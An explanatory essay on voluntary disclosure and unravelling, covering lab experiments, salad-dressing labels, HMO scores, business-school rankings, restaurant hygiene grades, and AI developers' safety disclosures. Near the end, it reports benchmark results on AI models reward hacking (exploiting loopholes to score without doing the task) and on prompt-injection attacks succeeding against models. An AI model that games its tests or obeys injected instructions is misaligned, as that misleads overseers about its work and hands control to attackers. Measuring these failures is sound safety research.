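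Their own experiment also shows the effect of learning. In one group of sessions, with 90 people, players saw the secret number after every round, along with whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings. When the sender reported nothing, the average guess was 1.9 across all rounds, falling from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15. By then the average hidden number was 1.46, so receivers had almost stopped overestimating. Senders responded by reporting more of their 2s, and in the last five rounds they reported two-thirds of them.

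Without feedback, guesses fell a little over the 45 rounds, but so did the hidden numbers, and receivers still guessed about half a point too high at the end. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough unless they get repeated feedback.

The feedback also has to be about the receiver's own mistakes. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, enough to work out the average hidden number. In the next five rounds, these players' guesses after a blank did not fall significantly and, if anything, rose. But people who were told that their last guess was too high guessed lower the next time they saw a blank. A public campaign explaining that silent firms tend to be worse might therefore do little.

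Naive receivers may not be the only reason unravelling is incomplete, because some sellers may fail to disclose even when they would benefit from it. In a labour-market experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), a computer played the receiver, so no receiver could be naive. Farina and Leccese note that unravelling was still incomplete.

### Disclosure that is hard to read

A law can require firms to disclose information, but firms usually still choose how to present it. American public companies must file annual reports, for example, and the average report grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. General Electric's report for 2014 was 257 pages long.

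Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested whether people would use complexity to hide bad news. They had 294 people play 30 rounds with full feedback. The sender had to disclose a secret number between 1 and 10 truthfully, but could split it into as many as 20 numbers. A sender with a 4 could simply show the receiver a 4, or could show 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 4. The receiver then had a minute to guess the secret number.

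The unravelling argument applies to complexity as it does to silence, so only senders with a 1, the lowest value, should be willing to use long reports.

Senders used short reports (five numbers or fewer) less than half of the time. Those with a 9 or 10 chose them in more than 72 per cent of cases, and those with a 1 or 2 chose long reports (15 numbers or more) about as often. Senders with middling numbers used long reports about a third of the time.

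Long reports worked because receivers misread them in the sender's favour. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1, but only 0.4 too low when it was 10. A sender whose number was 2 earned 71 per cent more than he would have if receivers had known every number. Receivers earned 30 to 33 per cent less than they would have with full unravelling.

Most receivers understood that a long report was a bad sign. When asked after the game about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, they put the average secret number at 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so if anything they were too suspicious, and only 12.6 per cent overestimated it. Yet during the game, their guesses for such reports had averaged 4.2.

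Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains part of this gap. On a separate test of adding 20 numbers, 33.8 per cent of people overestimated how well they had done. A receiver who trusts his own arithmetic too much does not consider whether his answer is plausible. Suppose that of 100 long reports, 95 add up to a low number and 5 add up to 7, and that a receiver adds correctly half of the time. If his wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine numbers, he will get 7 by mistake for about five of the low reports and correctly for two or three of the reports that add up to 7. An answer of 7 is therefore right only about one time in three. A receiver who is sure of his sums will still guess 7, even if he knows that long reports usually mean low numbers.

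Feedback reduced receivers' mistakes, but long reports still led them to guess too high. Receivers overestimated by about as much in the last ten rounds as they had overall, and senders with numbers of 5 or below still chose reports averaging more than ten numbers. In the simpler game, by contrast, feedback had almost eliminated naivety about silence. With a long report, a receiver has to doubt his own reading as well as the sender's motives.

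Other researchers have found that complexity can benefit senders even when readers are rational. In an experiment by De Clippel and Rozen (2020), most senders deliberately made the truth hard to read, but senders couldn't always carry out their choice. A hard-to-read report might therefore have come from a sender who wanted to be clear, so readers had less reason to assume the worst.

### Users choosing between AI systems

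Erlei and colleagues built a lemons market of AI systems in the laboratory. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions, either alone or by delegating to one of ten systems. They judged whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a lemon about 15 per cent.

The researchers varied the number of lemons: three, six or nine out of ten. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, and one group, with nine lemons, saw a data quality score as well. A low accuracy score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had a high score, as a system might if it did well on a benchmark but badly in practice.

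With six lemons, the accuracy score should have changed people's decisions. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55 per cent of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. A system chosen at random would earn 13.5, so people without scores should have worked alone. But four of the six systems with a high score were good, so choosing one of those six at random would earn 19.5.

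With six lemons, people who saw accuracy scores earned about 24 more coins per block of ten decisions than those who saw none. With three lemons, they earned about 36 more. With nine, when only one in four high-scoring systems was good, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing both accuracy and data-quality scores raised earnings by 91 coins compared with showing neither.

The accuracy score helped people choose better among the AI systems, but it did not change how often they used AI or improve their decisions about whether to use it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own ability, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for reasons the score didn't address.

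Participants learned after each decision whether their answer was right, but their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved over the 30 decisions. They overestimated the number when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. The pool of systems changed after each decision, so participants had to piece together an overall picture from separate right and wrong answers. Receivers in the game with secret numbers got stronger feedback, because they learned the exact number a blank had hidden.

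The experiment provides little evidence about how people interpret silence, because no seller chose what to disclose. The researchers showed the same kinds of score for all ten systems, so a person who saw no scores had no reason to suspect any one system and was correct to treat each as average. Nobody had to choose between a system with a score and one whose maker had withheld it. A test of the sceptical inference would need a player to act as each system's seller and decide whether to publish or hide its score.

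### Where buyers get the feedback they need

Feedback makes a buyer sceptical only if he repeatedly chooses a silent seller, discovers how good the product was and connects his disappointment with the missing information. In the sessions with feedback, receivers saw a blank about a third of the time, so over 45 rounds each had several chances to learn from one.

Jin and colleagues expect buyers to learn to treat silence as bad news when it concerns qualities such as the crunchiness of breakfast cereal or whether a T-shirt keeps its colour, because buyers notice these straight away and soon buy again. They are more doubtful about the fat content of salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which a customer can't easily check even after the meal. Most people buy houses and cars too rarely to get much practice. Jin and colleagues conclude that when buyers get little feedback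 about an attribute, a law may have to require disclosure to make every seller disclose. Their work on complexity suggests that the law would also have to control how firms present the information.

Buyers who purchase often can learn from feedback to distrust silence about experience qualities, but not about credence qualities. A user who picks an unrated AI system will most likely never see one of its rare, serious failures, so their experience will give them no reason to distrust unrated systems.

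## What happened in markets where disclosure was voluntary

Researchers who study real markets often see only which sellers disclosed, whereas a laboratory experimenter sets the cost of disclosure and knows every hidden number. In the most useful field studies, researchers could also learn what the silent sellers withheld, either because a law later forced them to reveal it or because an inspector had recorded it anyway.

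### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, American food makers could usually choose whether to put a nutrition label on their products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Shoppers could therefore guess that an unlabelled dressing was fairly fatty, but fat content varied widely among these dressings. Once the law required labels on all of them, the fattest lost a significant share of their sales.

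Unravelling had clearly begun, but it stopped well before the worst product. Labels cost little and makers know their recipes, so the most likely explanation is that shoppers didn't infer enough from a missing label. But the fall in sales doesn't prove this. If the unlabelled dressings had between 6 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly assumed an average of 12, a dressing with 18 grams would still lose customers when its label appeared. A fall in sales across the unlabelled dressings as a whole would be better evidence that shoppers had underestimated their fat content.

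Even if shoppers were sceptical, that would not explain why the maker of a dressing with 8 grams of fat didn't disclose it, when doing so could have set the dressing apart from fattier ones. The maker may have thought the gain too small to justify a new label, and may also have worried that people who buy rich dressings don't want to be reminded of the fat.

### Health plans that kept their scores private

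Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American health plans that typically pay only for care from doctors who have joined the plan. Members can't easily judge the quality of that care. In 1991 an independent body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), began to accredit HMOs that applied. Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, followed HMOs' decisions about whether to apply up to 1998. By then 36 per cent of HMOs had applied, and these covered 69 per cent of HMO patients.

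The plans that applied were about four times as large, on average, as those that didn't. Cost probably explains part of this. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. The total was up to $1 per member for a plan with 100,000 members and up to $20 per member for a plan with 5,000.

Cost is a weaker explanation for why most HMOs did not use the other way of disclosing. From 1996, HMOs could also let the NCQA publish standard statistics, such as how many women the plan screened for breast cancer, along with the results of a member survey. The NCQA charged no fee, though plans had to collect the data. Only about 30 per cent of HMOs released their scores each year. Dranove and Jin point out that some of the others reported their data to the NCQA but told it not to publish them under the plan's name. These plans had already paid to collect evidence of their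 quality, so neither opacity nor cost can explain why they withheld it.

Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and health plan performance* that HMOs that made their data public scored significantly better on average than those that did not, both on the clinical measures and in members' opinions. But Dranove and Jin cite a study in which the two groups overlapped, so some plans that withheld their data were better than some that disclosed it.

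Plans could also stop disclosing after a bad year. In 2002, researchers at Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Harvard Medical School reported that as many as half of the HMOs in the NCQA's system stopped publishing their scores from one year to the next. Low-scoring plans were at least three times as likely to drop out as the best ones. One of the researchers, David Himmelstein, warned in KFF Health News' *HMOs with Low Ratings More Likely Than Higher-Rated HMOs To Keep Scores Secret* that average published scores could rise while care stayed the same or got worse. For example, if five plans have quality 1 to 5 and the worst two withdraw, the published average rises from 3 to 4 although no patient gets better care.

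Patients could have punished the plans that withdrew, but few seem to have paid attention to the ratings. Dranove and Jin report an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7 per cent of retired federal employees to change their health plan. With so few patients responding, plans had little to gain from publishing a good score or to lose from hiding a bad one.

Jin mainly studied competition, comparing about 3,000 counties over eight years. Jin found that the number of rivals a firm had affected whether it disclosed, contrary to the simplest version of the unravelling argument. In counties with more HMOs, the first application for accreditation came sooner and at least one plan was more likely to apply. But a smaller share of plans applied overall, and it was less likely that all of them would.

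According to Jin, HMOs used disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals. More than 60 per cent of applicants got full accreditation, so a plan that applied after its rivals would probably end up looking like them. This fits the models in which disclosure makes price competition fiercer. But Jin warns that the results are correlations. Counties where tastes vary more may attract more HMOs and also have room for both accredited and unaccredited plans.

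*Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* (Jung, 2010) suggests another motive, peculiar to insurance. A plan that proves it is good at treating diabetes may attract diabetics, who cost more to cover, so it might prefer that buyers not know how good it is. Jung concludes that unravelling led HMOs to disclose, but not completely. In Jin's data, however, HMOs that applied for accreditation tended to serve areas with more health risks from smoking, diabetes and excess weight, which Jin takes as a sign that sicker people care more about quality. Both effects could be present, and the figures for applicants can't separate them.

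### Business schools and their rankings

Magazines rank business schools whether or not the schools want to be ranked, but each school decides whether to mention its rankings on its own website. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the main web pages of 240 American schools in the spring of 2012 and found that 65 per cent mentioned at least one ranking. Adding a line of text to a website costs almost nothing, so cost is not a plausible reason for the rest to leave rankings out.

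The highest-ranked schools were the least likely to mention a ranking. Only 9 per cent of those in the top ten of *U.S. News & World Report* did so, which seems to have been a single school. The figure was 40 per cent for schools ranked 11 to 25 and 87.5 per cent for those ranked 26 to 50. It then fell gradually to about two-thirds among the lowest-ranked schools and those that *U.S. News* did not rank.

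Luca and Smith interpret top schools' silence about their rankings as countersignalling, since applicants already know that Stanford is good. In support, they found that business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were less likely to mention a ranking. But top schools may simply have thought the information redundant, which would produce the same pattern without any attempt to signal. Luca and Smith reply that rankings affect applications even to the best schools, so a school that omitted its ranking gave up something useful.

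Schools also chose which honours to display. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the *Princeton Review*'s list of about 300 good business schools, which isn't in order of quality, but 30 per cent of the schools that *U.S. News* left unranked did. Almost every school in the sample was accredited by the main association of business schools, but no top-ten school mentioned it, compared with 78 per cent of unranked schools. A weaker school benefits from these certificates because they put it in the same group as Stanford, but they are too coarse to help a very good school.

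Of the schools that mentioned a ranking, 72 per cent left out details that might have made it less impressive. A school in 20th place would say it was in the "top 20", and the best school in the Northeast would call itself "top-ranked" without mentioning the region. A sceptical reader would take "top 20" to mean 20th, as Grossman's buyers do with boxes of apples. Schools seem to have expected applicants to be less careful, since so many left out these details. They could also choose which ranking to cite. The top tens of five publications included 15 different schools, all of which could truthfully claim a top-ten place.

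A school that leaves its ranking off its website hides very little, because anyone can look the ranking up. Luca and Smith's results are therefore better evidence of what schools think is worth advertising than of what they can conceal.

A school can go further and decline to take part in a ranking. An Oxford analysis of 144 MBA programmes found that skipping a ranking can help a school as much as topping one, depending on how it does in the others (Ethier, 2026, *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'*). Moos (2026), in *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be A Losing Strategy For Business Schools*, writes that schools that skip some rankings can attract more interest from students than schools that chase them all. He compares schools that skip rankings to the French chef Sébastien Bras, who asked Michelin in 2017 to take back his three stars.

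A school could not gain by skipping a ranking if students assumed the worst about any school missing from it. But if a school appears in four rankings and not in a fifth, students can still judge it by the four. Schools also choose which rankings to skip, so the result doesn't show that a school picked at random would gain by dropping one.

### Hygiene grades in Maricopa County

Restaurant grading in Maricopa County, Arizona, comes closest to a direct test of unravelling. Inspectors visit each restaurant unannounced about twice a year. From October 2011, the inspector began each visit by asking the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade, from A to D. If the manager said yes, the county published the grade online and gave the restaurant a card it could choose to display. If the manager declined, the county's website listed the restaurant as "not participating". The county published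 the violations either way, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could work out the grade that each restaurant that declined would have received.

A study of about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013 found that restaurants accepted a grade in only 58 per cent of them, although it was free. The rate was 66 per cent for an A, 49 per cent for a B and 30 per cent for a C or D.

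"Not participating" was slightly bad news about a restaurant's hygiene. Across all inspections, 62 per cent earned an A and 9 per cent earned a C or D. Among inspections of restaurants that did not disclose their grades, 49 per cent would have earned an A and 14 per cent a C or D. A diner who assumed from this label that the kitchen was filthy would usually have been wrong.

At their most recent inspection, 60 per cent of restaurants with no violations chose to disclose by accepting a grade, compared with 67 per cent of those that earned an A with one to three minor violations. Among restaurants with lower grades, the cleaner ones disclosed more often, as one would expect.

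Bederson and colleagues looked at the review site Yelp to find out why. Among the A-grade restaurants listed there, 67 per cent of those that did not disclose their grade had at least four stars, compared with 49 per cent of those that did. The restaurants that did not disclose were also twice as likely to have more than 60 reviews, and countersignalling predicts both differences.

Bederson and colleagues argue that popular restaurants were not declining grades because they were full every night and had nothing to gain. If that were the reason, good reviews should have made B restaurants less willing to disclose too, but the reviews had no such effect. The researchers also tested whether restaurants declined for fear of a bad result, since managers had to decide before the inspection. Restaurants with erratic records were no less likely to accept a grade than those with steady ones, and restaurants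 that had already published an A were more likely to accept the next grade.

But countersignalling explains only a small part of why restaurants in Maricopa declined grades. Spotless restaurants declined just seven percentage points more often than other A restaurants, a third of which also declined, as did more than half of B restaurants. Bederson and colleagues say they don't know what deterred so many. A restaurant got no grade if nobody made a choice, which might have happened because the owner was out when the inspector came or because the staff found it easier not to decide. Restaurants mostly repeated their previous choice, so habit may have mattered as much as strategy.

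Diners' attention probably mattered too. Local newspapers covered the grades when the county introduced them and then lost interest. Restaurants inspected in the first three months were still more likely than others to disclose their grade at their latest inspection (58 per cent against 52 per cent). A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood. Of the 21 with a grade online, only seven displayed the card, and all seven had an A. The 14 that did not display it were eight with an A and six with a B or C, so a diner at the door could not have concluded much from a missing card.

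Jin, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that a system in which only half of the restaurants have a letter grade may confuse diners and defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Voluntary and compulsory cards in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards to restaurants after inspections. Some municipalities required restaurants to display the card, while others let restaurants choose. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after the cards were introduced, inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the improvement in health, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

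In a later summary of these results, Jin says that hygiene improved substantially under both rules and that the difference between them was too small to matter economically. The unravelling argument predicts this. If diners distrust a restaurant with no card in the window, a restaurant that is free to hide a C has nearly as much reason to clean its kitchen as one that must display it.

Los Angeles may have done better than Maricopa because its restaurants already had their grades when they decided whether to display them, and because the card was in the window instead of on a website. But restaurants in the voluntary areas may also have improved for reasons unrelated to diners' suspicion. They competed with nearby restaurants that had to post, and they may have expected their own municipality to make posting compulsory soon.

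There is also some doubt about whether hygiene grades work at all. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, called the evidence for them sparse and examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. If the cards had little effect whether posting was voluntary or compulsory, we could learn nothing about unravelling from the similar results.

More recent evidence from San Francisco suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores when they can't miss them. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), Dai and Luca worked with the city and Yelp to put the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. Before the scores were posted there, diners evidently had not fully worked out which restaurants to avoid. Restaurants had no say in whether their scores appeared, so they could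 not withhold low ones.

### Films, used cars and website seals

Film distributors usually let critics see a film before it opens. When they don't, it is probably because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) attribute the withholding of films from critics to "limited strategic thinking", meaning that some filmgoers are naive readers, like many of the players in the laboratory games. These filmgoers learn how good the film was only after paying.

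On eBay, people often bid on used cars they can't inspect first. The seller's description forms part of the contract, so a seller who posts photographs of a car without rust and delivers a rusty one has breached it. This makes the photographs close to hard evidence. Dranove and Jin describe work by Lewis, who treated professional listing software as a sign that a seller could post photographs easily. Sellers with the software posted far more photographs than average, and sellers who switched to it posted more than they had before. A seller may therefore leave out a photograph only because uploading it is a nuisance, as models of costly disclosure predict.

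Hotz and Xiao note that lobbying by the used-car dealers' trade association in 1976 led the government to abandon federal rules on inspecting used cars and disclosing the results.

Disclosure can also mislead buyers when the certifier does little checking. Dranove and Jin cite a 2006 study by Edelman of websites certified as trustworthy by a company called TRUSTe. Sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe did not check its customers thoroughly, so dishonest sites could get the seal, and they had the most to gain from it. Buyers who trusted sites less for lacking a seal would have been avoiding the safer group.

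### Comparing the markets

| Market | How many disclosed | Who stayed silent | Premises that may have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing | All low-fat dressings and a minority of the rest | Most higher-fat dressings, including the fattest | Buyers draw the inference; proof costs almost nothing |
| HMO accreditation | 36% by the end of 1998 | Mostly smaller plans | Proof costs almost nothing; sellers always want to look better |
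| HMO scores | About 30% a year | Worse plans on average, with some good ones | Buyers draw the inference; sellers always want to look better |
| Business school rankings | 65% | Nearly all of the top ten and a third of unranked schools | Proof separates the best from the rest |
| Maricopa hygiene grades | 58% | A third of A restaurants and 70% of C and D restaurants | Buyers draw the inference; proof separates the best from the rest |

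Disclosure was most nearly complete among low-fat dressings and business schools ranked 26 to 50. Sellers in both groups had good news that buyers could easily understand and might not otherwise have known. The highest-quality sellers stayed silent where buyers had another way to recognise them, such as Yelp reviews or a famous name. A new firm with an excellent product has no such reputation, so these cases give it little reason to stay silent.

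The worst sellers concealed their quality most successfully where many others also disclosed nothing. The salad dressings highest in fat were sold alongside many lower-fat ones that also had no label. In Maricopa, half of the restaurants that did not disclose a grade would have earned an A, which helped hide those with a D. HMOs that withdrew their scores joined the majority of plans, which had never published any.

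It is hard to tell from such data why sellers stayed silent, because different causes can produce the same pattern. In the model with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose sellers disclose only if their quality is above 0.2. A disclosure cost of 0.1 would produce that threshold on its own, and so would having one naive buyer in four or one seller in 16 without proof. Real markets probably have all three to some degree.

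The researcher could separate these explanations by also looking at silent sellers' quality and prices. If some silent sellers are very good, they may have lacked proof. If all of them are below 0.2, their prices show whether the cost of disclosure or buyers' naivety kept them silent. When disclosure is costly, silent sellers get 0.1 on average, which is what their products are worth. When one buyer in four is naive, they get 0.2 on average, and a law that forced them to disclose would halve their income. Mathios had sales figures from before and after such a law, but most researchers have only part of the data they need. Maricopa's records, for example, show how clean the silent restaurants were but not how clean diners thought they were.

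## What AI developers disclose about safety, and what can be checked

AI developers are harder to study than restaurants because no inspector has visited them all and recorded the information that some don't disclose. Several groups have scored developers anyway, usually without seeking their agreement. Some score a firm's practices, such as how it tests a model before release. Others score the documents in which a firm promises to run such tests, and a few test how the model behaves.

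Most of these groups see only what a firm publishes or chooses to tell them. A firm with a bad score may be doing little about safety, or doing a good deal and disclosing little of it. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as safety. This is a drawback for customers, but it helps in judging whether disclosure has unravelled.

### Has disclosure risen or fallen?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots. Researchers from Stanford and three other universities list 100 facts that a developer could publish, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers, and give the developer a point for each one it has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the third edition with the first two.

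| Edition | Firms scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The firms | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven firms, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method, which required firms to fill in a report covering every item. On average, each firm published something new on about 17 of the 100 items. Some of this was easy to disclose. Several firms, for example, explained that they had not used human labour to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) compares the eight developers in both editions and finds gains in every area except access to data. Much of what firms had left undisclosed was therefore not embarrassing, and they published it when asked.

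The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the list. Only nine items stayed the same, and 55 were new. Many of the rest became stricter, so a firm that kept publishing the same facts could have lost points. But some firms did disclose less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six firms in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last.

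Participation may be a better guide, since it doesn't depend on how the researchers score the answers. In 2024, 14 of the 19 firms they contacted sent in a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One firm said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all do.

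The researchers used public information to score six of the firms that sent no report. These averaged 25, compared with 54 for the firms that sent one, but IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for most of the difference. The other four that sent reports (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged about 37, and Anthropic scored 46 without sending one.

This doesn't look much like unravelling. After IBM published nearly everything, the firms with the next-best facts to report should have followed, but most large developers stayed in the middle of the rankings. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

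The index also rewards disclosure whether the news is good or bad, so a firm that reports high energy use gets the same point as one that reports low energy use. IBM's score of 95 shows that IBM hides little, but not that its model is safe. A rival with a safer model and a score of 40 is therefore under no obvious pressure to disclose as much.

### What developers leave blank

Firms say much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 firms published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough detail to repeat those tests.

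Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while a report on its risks could help someone sue the developer. Evidence that a firm studied a danger carefully also shows that the firm knew about it. The firm can't choose who sees this evidence, just as a company that reports record profits can't keep them from encouraging its union.

Proprietary costs seem to explain other gaps. Developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and they regard computing power as a competitive advantage. On average they disclosed 15 per cent of the items about the properties of their data and 26 per cent of those about computing. But these costs can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its model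 at $10 million, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it.

No developer reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well without being any good, so a developer with little overlap would seem to have reason to disclose it. Perhaps no developer has measured the overlap, or perhaps none thinks customers would notice. Because none of them disclose it, customers can't infer anything about a particular developer from its silence.

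### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what firms do rather than just counting their disclosures. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine firms on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The experts read public documents and the firms' answers to a questionnaire. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* stresses that the grades are averages of expert opinion and that nobody audited the firms.

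The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In the December 2025 edition, which graded eight firms, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-, according to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The top grade in the summer 2025 edition was also a C+, but the institute has since changed the indicators and the list of firms.

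The institute rates firms without being asked, but firms choose whether to answer its questionnaire, so the exercise is in effect a small test of voluntary disclosure. In July 2026, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and the only firms to fail were three of these four. If better firms answer and worse ones stay silent, unravelling has at least begun.

However, the grades would look much the same if silence had lowered them. The experts had less evidence about firms that didn't answer, and ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. A firm with excellent safeguards would lose marks for keeping them private. The experts behave somewhat like sceptical buyers, so a customer who marks down a firm for its low grade and again for its silence may be counting the silence twice.

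A firm may also refuse because it objects to the test. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards. But Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

Tegmark told Axios that few firms had wanted to take part at first and that more than half now did. But the number did not rise between the last two editions. Five of eight firms answered in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine answered in July 2026. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as its latest.

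### What firms promise and what they can show

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks explaining how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these on 65 criteria borrowed mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores cover only what firms wrote, so they don't show whether firms followed the frameworks.

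Firms often avoided commitment by writing that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", and many did not make clear who would decide. A sceptical reader should assume the least that such a phrase allows, as Grossman's buyers do with "at least six apples". A firm that "may consider" a pause has not promised one. If it intended to pause, it could have said so, unless it didn't yet know what it would need to do.

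Stelling and colleagues offer a way to separate these two explanations. They combined the best score any firm achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54 per cent overall. On governance, which includes audits and responsibility for risk, the imaginary framework scored 75 per cent and the median firm 20. Other firms could copy such commitments, so their silence looks like a choice. On risk analysis, the imaginary framework scored only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well, so silence about it is closer to opacity.

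The Future of Life Institute's index reports that its four highest-ranked firms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found similar changes in the frameworks, often without explanation, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a firm had learned something or merely lowered its standards.

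Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies, the first of which signed in July 2023, had kept eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple 13 per cent and the average company 53 per cent.

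Firms scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 firms scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a firm broke its promise. A firm may keep its security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to do under this commitment.

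A year later, 8 of the 13 firms in the transparency index had published their measures against theft. The two samples differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some firms disclosed these measures because they were asked to for the index. They also think firms can give this much detail with little or no loss of security. In those cases, outsiders could not have reliably inferred what a firm was doing from its earlier silence.

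### Testing the model itself

An outsider who tests a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

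Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Google therefore had one of the safest models on this test and one of the worst on another. The unravelling argument applies to a single scale of quality, so it doesn't quite fit a firm that may be eager to publish one result and hide the other.

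These scores also only loosely match the grades for practices. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI a failing grade, yet both had models that cheated on at least half of the reward-hacking tests. The grades are for whole firms, and a firm may put more effort into its flagship than into a cheaper model.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A safety report helps customers only if it describes the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can confirm this for nine developers that offer customers access to their models over the internet. After release, a developer can retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests without changing the model's name. DeepSeek, for example, used one name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

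Seven of the nine developers published numerical results from safety tests, and six compared them with results from earlier versions. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, though some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the report. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives many results but refers to the model by general names. Customers can connect to dated versions, but the report doesn't specify which of them OpenAI tested.

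A good safety report is therefore weaker than hard evidence. Suppose that a model scored 0.9 when its developer tested it, that a changed model is worth 0.5 on average, and that a customer thinks one model in four has changed since its test. The report is then worth

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

A model that scored 0.3 would be worth 0.35 by the same reasoning. A careful developer that never changes its model gets the same 0.80 as one that does, because it can't prove that it made no changes.

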